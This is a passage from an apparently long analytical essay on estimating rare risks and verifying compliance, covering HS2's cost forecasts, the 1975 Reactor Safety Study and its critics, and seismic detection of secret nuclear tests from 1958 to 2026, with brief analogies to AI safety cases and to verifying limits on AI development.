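Mark Wild, HS2's chief executive, told MPs he was very confident in the new ranges. *HS2 boss says cost increase is ‘terrible news’* (Lancefield and Mansfield, 2026) reports that his reasons included checks against similar projects and five years' experience of what it costs to move a cubic metre of earth. This is better evidence than his predecessors had in 2020. But HS2 won't start laying track until 2029, and the cost of digging is little guide to the cost of signals or of connecting to the existing network. *DfT still faces ‘high level of uncertainty’ over HS2 costs, watchdog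 warns* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports that in June the National Audit Office also doubted that running slower trains would save as much as ministers thought.

HS2 also shows why the effects of a low first estimate can be so hard to undo. The Public Accounts Committee reports that the government had spent £46.8bn by March 2026, including money for the cancelled northern leg. Two years earlier, the committee had judged the shortened railway very poor value, with costs well above its benefits. An honest appraisal in 2026 can only compare the benefits with the remaining cost, because the rest has already been spent. The government now says that cancelling the project could cost as much as finishing it. If that's true, finishing is sensible, even though an accurate estimate at the start might have stopped the project. *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link*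 (Vickers, 2026) reported in November that the government of Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, also wanted to bring back the link to Manchester.

### Whether the correction works

Few studies have directly tested reference class forecasting, although governments widely recommend it. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with two standard methods on real projects and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. It did better when the past projects closely resembled the new one. But most of their projects were far smaller than a railway. In a 2019 case study of a large Danish public project, Tim Neerup Themsen found that the method had produced an inaccurate estimate.

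Raising every budget by 40% makes overruns rarer even if forecasts are no more accurate, and managers may spend a generous allowance because it is there. A more informative test of uplifts than a fall in overruns is whether about half of projects exceed budgets set at a 50% risk of overrun, and about a fifth exceed those set at a 20% risk. If hardly any do, the uplifts are too high, and the government is tying up money it could have used elsewhere.

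The reference class also has to be up to date. In 2018 Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the Department for Transport was still using the 2004 data. Newer and larger samples had a wider spread, so planners who added 57% were accepting more than the 20% risk they assumed. Even with perfect data, adding the same percentage to every rail estimate corrects only the average error and leaves the ranking of the projects unchanged, so a government still can't tell which line will overrun by 10% and which by 80%.

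The method's main weakness is that it needs similar finished projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest at least 20 to 30, and someone has to decide which projects are similar. They had data on 63 light rail projects, but found that these overran in much the same way as other railways, so putting them in a separate class would have discarded useful information. TIE instead moved its tram into a class of three roads and cut its starting uplift by a third. HS2's planners could find only one finished high-speed line in Britain. To use foreign lines, they would have had to decide how far costs in France or Japan, where land prices and planning laws are different, apply to Britain.

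## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, reference class forecasting could not have predicted meltdowns, because no American power reactor of the usual water-cooled kind had ever melted its core. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned a study to calculate the risk using the failure rates of a reactor's parts.

The AEC wanted the answer partly for Congress, which would soon have to decide whether to renew the Price-Anderson Act, a law that limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident. The best earlier figures came from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated in 1957 that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the AEC polled experts on the probability of such an accident,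 put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study. About 60 people worked on it over three years, mostly at the AEC's headquarters, and it cost about $4 million. Before they finished, Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975, and engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its document number. According to an NRC history, some AEC officials had wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

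### From pump failures to meltdowns

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Some branches end in a melted core. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards through everything that could cause it, including broken valves, careless maintenance and operators' mistakes. Engineers put a probability on each cause. They multiply the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and add them when any one would cause the failure. Adding is accurate enough when all the probabilities are small.

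Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has three pumps, any of which can cool the core alone, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three pumps fail one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), and the core melts once in a billion reactor-years. The method is attractive because engineers can easily measure how often a pump fails to start, while nobody could directly observe a meltdown rate that low.

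After screening thousands of possible accident sequences, the team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors running, as the NRC expected by about 1980, the chance of a core melt at any of them would be about 1 in 200 each year. The team said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which would put the core-melt rate between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They expected a typical meltdown to kill nobody and to do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant.

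### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in 20 has a cause that also disables the other two, such as a flood in the pump room or a mechanic making the same mistake on all three. The chance of losing all three is then about 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the earlier figure. The core would melt about once in two million reactor-years instead of once in a billion. If the calculation assumes independence, a fourth pump would cut the calculated risk by another factor of 100, but the real risk would hardly change if the same causes would disable that pump too.

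Rasmussen's team knew about this problem but had little data on shared causes of failure. For some systems, they calculated one probability assuming independence and another assuming a strong link, then took the square root of the product. One example was a group of three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when inserted into the core. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000, so three independent failures would coincide one time in a trillion. If 1% of failures affected all three rods, the figure would be one in a million. The square-root method gave one in a billion. An ordinary average of the two would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher, and nothing known about control rods justified using one method over the other.

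The NRC later hired a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, which started from a real failure of the whole shutdown system, found during a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany. One such failure in 659 reactor-years, lasting perhaps two weeks before a monthly test revealed it, implies that the system would be out of order about 6 times in 100,000 when needed. That was four or five times the estimate in WASH-1400, so as far as anyone can tell from one failure, the bad procedure had not produced a wildly wrong answer.

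A much more serious example occurred in March 1975, while the team was finishing its work. A worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules on separating their cables. At the worst point, the operators were topping up the reactor's water with a small pump meant for the control rods. They repaired the relief valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

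The team added an analysis of the fire, which estimated that it had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. The last four relief valves had stopped working after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out, but for part of this calculation the team treated the failures as random. Its formula therefore gave a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on one tank of gas has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

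There had been one such fire in roughly 200 reactor-years. Even if only 1 in 300 of these fires melts a core, as the team estimated, fire alone would cause a meltdown about once every 60,000 reactor-years. This would add about a third to the study's estimate of the total meltdown rate, yet WASH-1400 did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents.

### Reactors and meteorites

Few people read the technical volumes, which together were nearly a foot thick. Most relied on the executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with that from other hazards in the United States.

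| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Air crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

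The same summary put an American's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents. The NRC repeated several of these comparisons in its press release, and its chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive".

Critics objected most to how the team had counted deaths. The comparisons, graphed as "fatalities", included only people who would die soon after an accident, whereas most victims of a large release of radioactivity would die of cancer years later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the summary predicted 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which comes to about 5,000 over thirty years. At the same probability, the study predicted fewer than ten early deaths.

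The team disclosed this in a footnote, explaining that it had no comparable figures for the long-term effects of other disasters. It also gave the cancer figures a few pages later, next to the 17,000 cancers that the exposed population of ten million would normally have each year. An increase of 1% would be hard to detect, but the extra patients would be as ill as any others. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to change the label to "early fatalities". The team neither changed it nor answered them, which Lewis and colleagues called egregious.

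The comparisons also mixed different kinds of evidence. Statisticians had counted the 55,791 motor-vehicle deaths in 1969, but nobody had observed a reactor accident that killed people nearby, so the 1 in 5 billion estimate depended on every assumption in the trees. People also accept the risks of driving or flying for benefits that have nothing to do with electricity. The summary stated that it made no judgement on whether the nuclear risk was acceptable, but a table that put reactors level with meteorites strongly implied that it was.

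### What the Lewis group found

The NRC set up the review in 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. The seven members included past critics, past defenders and people who had not been involved. Their review was also commissioned, but Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence it.

The group called WASH-1400 a "conscientious and honest effort" and judged its method sound. It thought the method worked best for ranking accident sequences by importance, since a doubtful assumption often affects both sides of a comparison. Such ranking had already proved useful. The WASH-1400 team had traced the largest part of the meltdown risk at one reactor to a problem with its check valves, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it.

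They trusted the absolute figures much less. They could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that a factor of five understated the uncertainty. The team had little data on many components and handled failures with shared causes poorly. It had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump control that made one type of meltdown ten times less likely in one of the reactors studied.

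The team had defended its method by showing that fault trees predicted 50 observed failure rates to within a factor of four. The Lewis group noticed that these successes were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure depended on one part with a known failure rate. The comparisons did not test whether engineers could predict how a whole reactor would fail.

Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team "smoothed" its results by adding to the probability of each size of release 10% of the probability of the next larger and next smaller sizes, which raised the estimated risk without justification. The group also thought the team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry. People trying to make reactors look safer would be unlikely to make these choices, so overconfidence explains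 the narrow error range better than deliberate misrepresentation does. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty had been too small.

The nuclear industry disagreed with part of the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, drawing on work by the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. The institute had examined the calculations in more detail than the Lewis group, but its argument still depended on having found all the important accident sequences, which nobody could prove.

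Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the executive summary. They said it described the report poorly, played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty, and had "lent itself to misuse". Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the report. This is a clear case of selective framing, because the summary included the cancer estimates and the factor of five, but its headline comparisons left a much more comforting impression.

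### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a new policy statement, Hendrie (1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method, and told its staff to use the results to compare designs and set priorities, taking the criticisms into account. Anyone who asked for WASH-1400 would now get the Lewis review with it.

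Ten weeks later, on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

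Three backup pumps had started as designed, but someone had left valves closed on both of their pipelines, so no water got through for eight minutes. Investigators concluded that the delay added to the confusion but did not cause the meltdown. The closed valves were still an example of how one maintenance mistake can block three pumps at once.

WASH-1400 had identified transients (disturbances that require a shutdown), small leaks of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and all three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Regulators had concentrated instead on the sudden break of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings. The study's engineering chapters would have prepared an official for the accident better than its comparison of reactor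 risks with meteorites.

The study did not predict this particular accident, however, and "human error" is a broad category. Three Mile Island had a different design from the two reactors in the study, and its relief valve opened more readily after a disturbance. The Lewis group had warned that operators could make an accident much worse or much better in ways that event trees could hardly capture, and it saw no easy way to balance the two effects.

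The accident also fitted the prediction that most meltdowns would do little harm to the public. Little radioactivity escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on health. Cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion, but the study's estimate of less than $1 million explicitly excluded damage to the plant itself. The study's method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, remained in use after the accident, and the NRC says the method plays a major role in its regulation.

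### Checking an estimate of a rare event

By March 1979 American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of at least one core melt by then was only 2% if the true rate was 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 10% at the pessimistic end of the study's range, 1 in 4,000. Ending the count just after a core melt, however, makes the estimate look worse than it is. The United States has now accumulated about 5,000 reactor-years with no other core melt in a power reactor of this kind. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 22%, so a single accident is not very surprising.

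Water-cooled reactors of the same general type have run for about 16,000 reactor-years worldwide. Four of their cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, after a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled its power supplies. (Chernobyl, which exploded in 1986, was a different type.) The rate is therefore one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, which is five times the study's estimate and at the edge of its range. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the rate is one per 8,000.

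This choice greatly affects how the study is judged. If the rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of four or more independent meltdowns would be about 1%, so that many would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. The chance of two or more accidents would be about 19%, so they would be weak evidence. Treating the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent would repeat the mistake of multiplying the three pumps' failure probabilities, because the same wave hit all three reactors. But a calculation that leaves out shared causes will also miss accidents in which three cores melt at once.

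Two accidents, even if independent, are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The usual 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 66,000, a thirtyfold range that includes the study's estimate. It also assumes that the rate stayed the same everywhere for fifty years, although regulators and companies changed equipment and training after Three Mile Island. The accident record therefore can't show that the Lewis group was right to say the study understated its uncertainty. The evidence for that criticism is the faults the group found in the calculations.

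Accident-free operation could not quickly confirm such a low meltdown rate either. Engineers would need about 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, because a run that long would have about a 5% chance of occurring at that rate. One hundred reactors would take 600 years to accumulate that much experience. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the Lewis group, doubted that any calculation could justify much confidence in a rate well below what experience had already shown. Safety cases for AI models, which are arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, face the same difficulty when they rely on very low probabilities.

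Near misses provide more data. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor similar in design to Three Mile Island, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The core survived because they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at low power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how the NRC later searched 19,400 reports of incidents between 1969 and 1979 and found 52 incidents that had significantly raised the risk of a meltdown. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second.

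Analysts can estimate the probability that each incident would have ended in a melted core. Ten incidents with a 1 in 100 chance each, for example, would together count as a tenth of a meltdown. This method uses far more of the record than counting only meltdowns, but the probabilities come from event trees, so it is only partly an independent check.

In a later study of five plants, the NRC reported that engineers had since discovered new ways for reactors to fail, including leaking seals on the main coolant pumps, and new ways to recover. It advised readers to treat any core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution because of the remaining uncertainties.

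## Detecting secret nuclear tests, from 1958 to the present

In July 1958 scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six other countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. Fallout from hydrogen bombs had made a ban popular, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. But neither superpower trusted the other to comply, so a treaty needed verification, meaning checks that each country was keeping to the limits it had accepted.

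According to the history by Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the two governments disagreed about the purpose of this Conference of Experts. Soviet officials regarded it as a formality before a treaty, while American officials wanted to know whether a treaty was feasible.

The White House already had one favourable answer from April, when a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) The panel had data from just one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. The AEC, which also developed and tested nuclear weapons, first announced that no instrument more than 250 miles away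 had detected Rainier. After other scientists protested, it raised the figure to about 2,300 miles, based on a recording from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had picked up many other signals of about the same size that day.

### Detecting an explosion and identifying it

The scientists in Geneva agreed that explosions in the air or the oceans were fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so only its seismic waves can be detected at a distance. Identifying the source of those waves as an explosion rather than an earthquake is much harder than detecting them, because about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from the Rainier test.

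In 1958 the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should drop first at some stations. A clear drop at one station therefore rules out an explosion. The conference wanted at least five stations to get a strong signal from each event. If the ground at each of the five is equally likely to rise or drop first, all five will miss the drop in only one earthquake in 32.

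This requirement largely determined the size of the network. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the CIA's Herbert Scoville recounts that a Western team calculated it would take about 650 stations to identify one-kiloton explosions worldwide. Soviet scientists proposed about 100, which would never have given five clear signals from so small an explosion. The Western delegation then suggested designing for five kilotons, and both sides agreed on 160 to 170 land-based posts and about ten ships. With these, the experts expected to identify at least 90% of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion. The delegates had made the network affordable by relaxing the standard, so their finding that it was feasible applied to explosions five times larger than those first considered.

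Even then, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would look like possible explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, an article in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, treated this as a serious weakness and calculated that one side would have to suspect the other of cheating two to eight times a month. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, complained that the experts had also ignored deliberate concealment.

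Scoville thought the system would deter any secret test above one kiloton if the treaty guaranteed inspections. He noted that Soviet scientists had pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton explosions, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. He predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a ban rather than risk being caught cheating. The three powers stopped testing that autumn. The Soviet Union openly resumed in 1961, although by then no government had a binding obligation not to test.

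### The reversal

In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests in Nevada. Only two of the eight underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave seismic data good enough to check the Geneva estimates. The signals were about 60% as strong as the Rainier data had implied, and the first motion was harder to read at long distances. Seismologists concluded that the Geneva experts' claims about five-kiloton explosions applied instead to explosions of about 20 kilotons. The experts had overestimated the signals partly because the best stations near Rainier had recorded unusually strong ones, a risk with any estimate based on one explosion.

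The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told officials on 30 December that underground explosions were nearly as detectable as before and that the significant change was in identification. A week earlier, the AEC had written that the system's "detection capability" was probably much less than scientists had thought, and had proposed banning only atmospheric tests for the time being. The distinction between detection and identification matters to a country considering a secret test, because a tremor that is detected but not identified can still bring inspectors.

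Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, asked how airtight the controls had to be. The president's science advisers wrote in a paper that if a treaty allowed underground tests below 20 kilotons, there would be little risk of undetected violations, but both sides could go on developing weapons. A one-kiloton limit would stop most of that development, but with a much greater risk of cheating. They wrote that a judgement of how far inspections would deter cheating "cannot be made on technical grounds alone".

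In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year between 100 and 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. According to Richards and Zavales, Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes above magnitude 4 (20,000 a year worldwide, when the modern figure is about 7,500) and underestimated how small a tremor the network could detect. He had also overestimated how large a bomb it takes to produce a tremor of a given magnitude. Seismologists relate magnitude, m, to yield in kilotons, Y, with formulas like these:

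| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| Used by Romney around 1960: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, published in 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

The last formula differs from the others because rock at the Soviet site transmits seismic waves better. An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground and reported that it had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, refused to accept the report without more details, but the reported result was roughly what a seismologist would expect today.

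### How to muffle a bomb

Latter had already given opponents of a ban a stronger argument early in 1959, when he proposed that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a very large underground cavity. When a bomb explodes tightly packed in rock, it crushes and permanently displaces the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls. If the pressure is too low to deform the rock permanently, the walls flex slightly and spring back, so the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this effect, which seismologists call decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

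That March, the White House's new Panel on Seismic Improvement, led by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, examined the idea. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, which reported the panel's analysis to the president's science adviser, gave a theoretical reduction in signal by a factor of about 700 compared with Rainier. But the panel concluded only that a reduction of "ten or more" was possible. It had some evidence for ten, because two Hardtack II explosions of similar yield had produced signals that differed by that much, although nobody had tried to muffle either. It had no such evidence for 700. The panel did not know how much pressure rock could take or how often it was cracked, and it could not explain why explosions in the open air had produced waves about 30 times stronger than the theory predicted.

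The panel also calculated that muffling a one-kiloton explosion would take a spherical cavity 33 metres in radius, or about 150,000 cubic metres, and that the volume would grow in proportion to the yield. Washing a cavity out of a salt dome would cost about $1 million per kiloton. In theory, a network that could detect five kilotons would miss a muffled explosion of 3,500 kilotons, but by the same figures the cavity would be a kilometre across and cost $3.5 billion. Muffling was therefore a realistic worry only for much smaller bombs.

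Bethe, who wanted a test ban, and Latter signed the analysis and presented the theory together in Geneva later that year. The Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. They eventually accepted the theory but doubted that it would work in practice.

Small chemical explosions in 1960 supported Latter's idea, reducing the seismic signal by a factor of less than 300. In 1966 the United States tried it with a nuclear device in Mississippi, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than that of a tightly packed explosion. That reduction was well above the panel's cautious figure but well below the theoretical ones. But the engineers used a cavity left in the salt by an earlier five-kiloton explosion, which a country testing in secret could not have set off without revealing itself.

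### The same evidence for and against a ban

The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, from January 1959, acknowledges that all the estimates depended on a small sample of explosions. In it, Berkner's panel recommends improving the network by studying slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface, adding unmanned stations, using 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and lowering instruments into deep holes. The panel was certain that vigorous research would also produce improvements nobody could yet predict.

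In *Letter From McCone to John Foster Dulles*, AEC chairman John McCone used the same report to argue for leaving underground tests out of the treaty. He quoted the panel's statement that instruments in deep holes might improve detection tenfold, "provided that the technological problems" could be solved, and he underlined that condition. He wanted underground tests to continue until experiments had proved the improvements. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who supported a ban, accepted the Hardtack II data as genuine. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, he said the data did not show that a detection system was infeasible, because new techniques might restore its performance.

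McCone and Humphrey agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about what to do while the answer was uncertain. Their preferences probably influenced that disagreement, since the AEC wanted to go on testing and McCone's proposal would have let it. But the lack of data explains the mistakenly pessimistic estimates better than the AEC's interests do. Those interests can't explain why scientists who favoured a ban had also accepted the Hardtack II data and the theory of muffling.

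The negotiators spent much of the next four years debating how many inspections would be enough. The United States at first wanted about 20 a year in the Soviet Union but by early 1963 was asking for eight to ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. By then American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union.

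If there were 12 such earthquakes and one secret test in a year, inspectors who picked eight of the 13 events at random would have a 62% chance of visiting the test site. With only three inspections, the chance would be 23%. But a country developing a new weapon would probably need several tests. If it carried out three in a year, three inspections would have about a 50% chance of reaching at least one. Even at the right site, inspectors might find nothing, because proving a violation could mean drilling hundreds of feet for radioactive rock. Seismologists could help to estimate these odds, but they had no special authority on whether a 50% risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, or how much harm a few undetected tests would do. Proposals to verify limits on AI development raise the same question of how much cheating to tolerate.

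In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests and included no inspections. Better seismology might not have been enough to secure a complete ban, because many in Congress opposed one and the American military chiefs supported even the limited treaty only on condition that underground testing continued. Over the next three decades, countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests.

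### What the research changed

Before 1960, seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided roughly that much through Vela Uniform, a Defense Department research programme on detecting underground tests. The programme paid for about 125 standardised seismic stations around the world, whose records also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

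Better records soon reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40. Instruments in deep holes improved the ratio of signal to background noise by a factor of five to ten, close to the tenfold gain McCone had doubted.

Some of the research made detection look harder. When the United States exploded a three-kiloton nuclear device in a salt deposit in New Mexico in 1961, seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, where it would have passed for an earthquake. Its true depth was about 350 metres. First motion also proved very unreliable, because it often disappears in the background noise.

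Surface waves solved most of the problem of telling earthquakes from explosions. When the waves that travel through the Earth's interior are equally strong, an earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion does. For an American test in the Aleutian Islands, the surface waves gave a magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong interior waves would have given about 6.1. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the earthquake's surface waves would have been about 160 times larger. The average difference is smaller, a factor of about six in one set of Nevada data, but still enough to separate the two groups. In 1959, Berkner's panel had listed surface waves among its promising methods and conservatively estimated that they would identify a quarter of the earthquakes in question.

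Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the American government had wanted in 1963. They also think the Geneva network would have detected tremors ten times smaller than its designers had hoped. That second judgement is partly hindsight, since they base it on modern stations with better instruments. Richards has also received research funding for decades from the agencies that monitor tests, which gives him some motive to think the money was well spent. But the basic finding rests on a large record of real explosions, much of it from tests that a complete ban would have stopped.

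### The modern network

In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force. Its monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, coincidentally the number planned in Geneva. It also has instruments that detect sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. General John Shalikashvili, President Clinton's adviser on the treaty, asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical objections. The academy's committee included Richards and Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. It reported in 2002 that the network, once completed, could identify unconcealed explosions in hard rock down to about 0.1 kilotons across most of the northern hemisphere. It judged that even with muffling and other tricks,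 no country could confidently hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

The committee then asked what a country could gain from smaller tests, a question the Geneva experts had not had to answer. It concluded that an experienced nuclear power could learn something useful from them, but that they would not let a country develop and trust an advanced hydrogen bomb. A second committee reached similar conclusions in 2012, after monitoring had improved further. It expected such a bomb to need tests of several kilotons, which the network and American intelligence would probably detect even if the tester tried to hide them. Opponents could accept these conclusions and still reject the treaty if they thought a rival would gain a dangerous advantage from small tests.

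North Korea has provided the best practical trial of the network. It carried out six underground nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all of them. The first released less than a kiloton, yet more than 20 stations recorded it, although the network was far from complete. About two weeks later, instruments in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that matched the test. No station found such gases after the larger test of 2009, so they can't be relied on as evidence. North Korea announced its tests and made no known attempt to muffle them, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a country tried to hide.

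The network can also help clear a country of suspicion. In August 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a secret test after a small tremor near its Arctic test site. Seismologists showed that the tremor came from under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and experts convened by the CIA agreed that it was not a nuclear explosion.

### The dispute over very small tests

The American government interprets the 1996 treaty as banning nuclear explosions of any size, and no seismic network can verify compliance with such a ban. In 2019 American intelligence officials accused Russia of carrying out tests with a small nuclear yield, but published no seismic evidence. Russia denied the accusation.

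In February 2026 the United States made a more specific accusation. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said China had carried out a muffled test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. A station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Yeaw said it was almost certainly a single explosion and that the data did not fit an earthquake or mining. China denied the test and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the level of about 500 tons at which the network can detect a nuclear explosion, so nobody could confidently determine the cause from those data alone.

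The formula relating magnitude to yield at the main Soviet test site gives a rough idea of the difficulty. A tightly packed explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about five tons. The yield would be about 120 tons if muffling had weakened the signal by a factor of ten, and about 1,600 tons if it had done so by a factor of 70. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula comes from much larger explosions in different rock. The calculation also assumes that there was an explosion, which is disputed.

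Yeaw may have had secret intelligence that supported his conclusion. But his government had a reason to want the accusation believed, because President Donald Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test its weapons on an equal basis with other countries. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, then said the planned tests would produce no nuclear explosion. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) explains that he meant "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A distant seismometer could not distinguish such an experiment from a nuclear explosion with a yield of a few kilograms.

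American scientists are still running the kind of experiments that Berkner's panel recommended in 1959. In October 2023 they set off 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosives in an underground chamber in Nevada, the largest step so far in a series of seven experiments, and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned two more for 2026 and 2027. On 30 September 2026 the government set off another underground chemical explosion, which was meant to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion imitated a muffled test of the kind that China allegedly carried out.

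## Replacing ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

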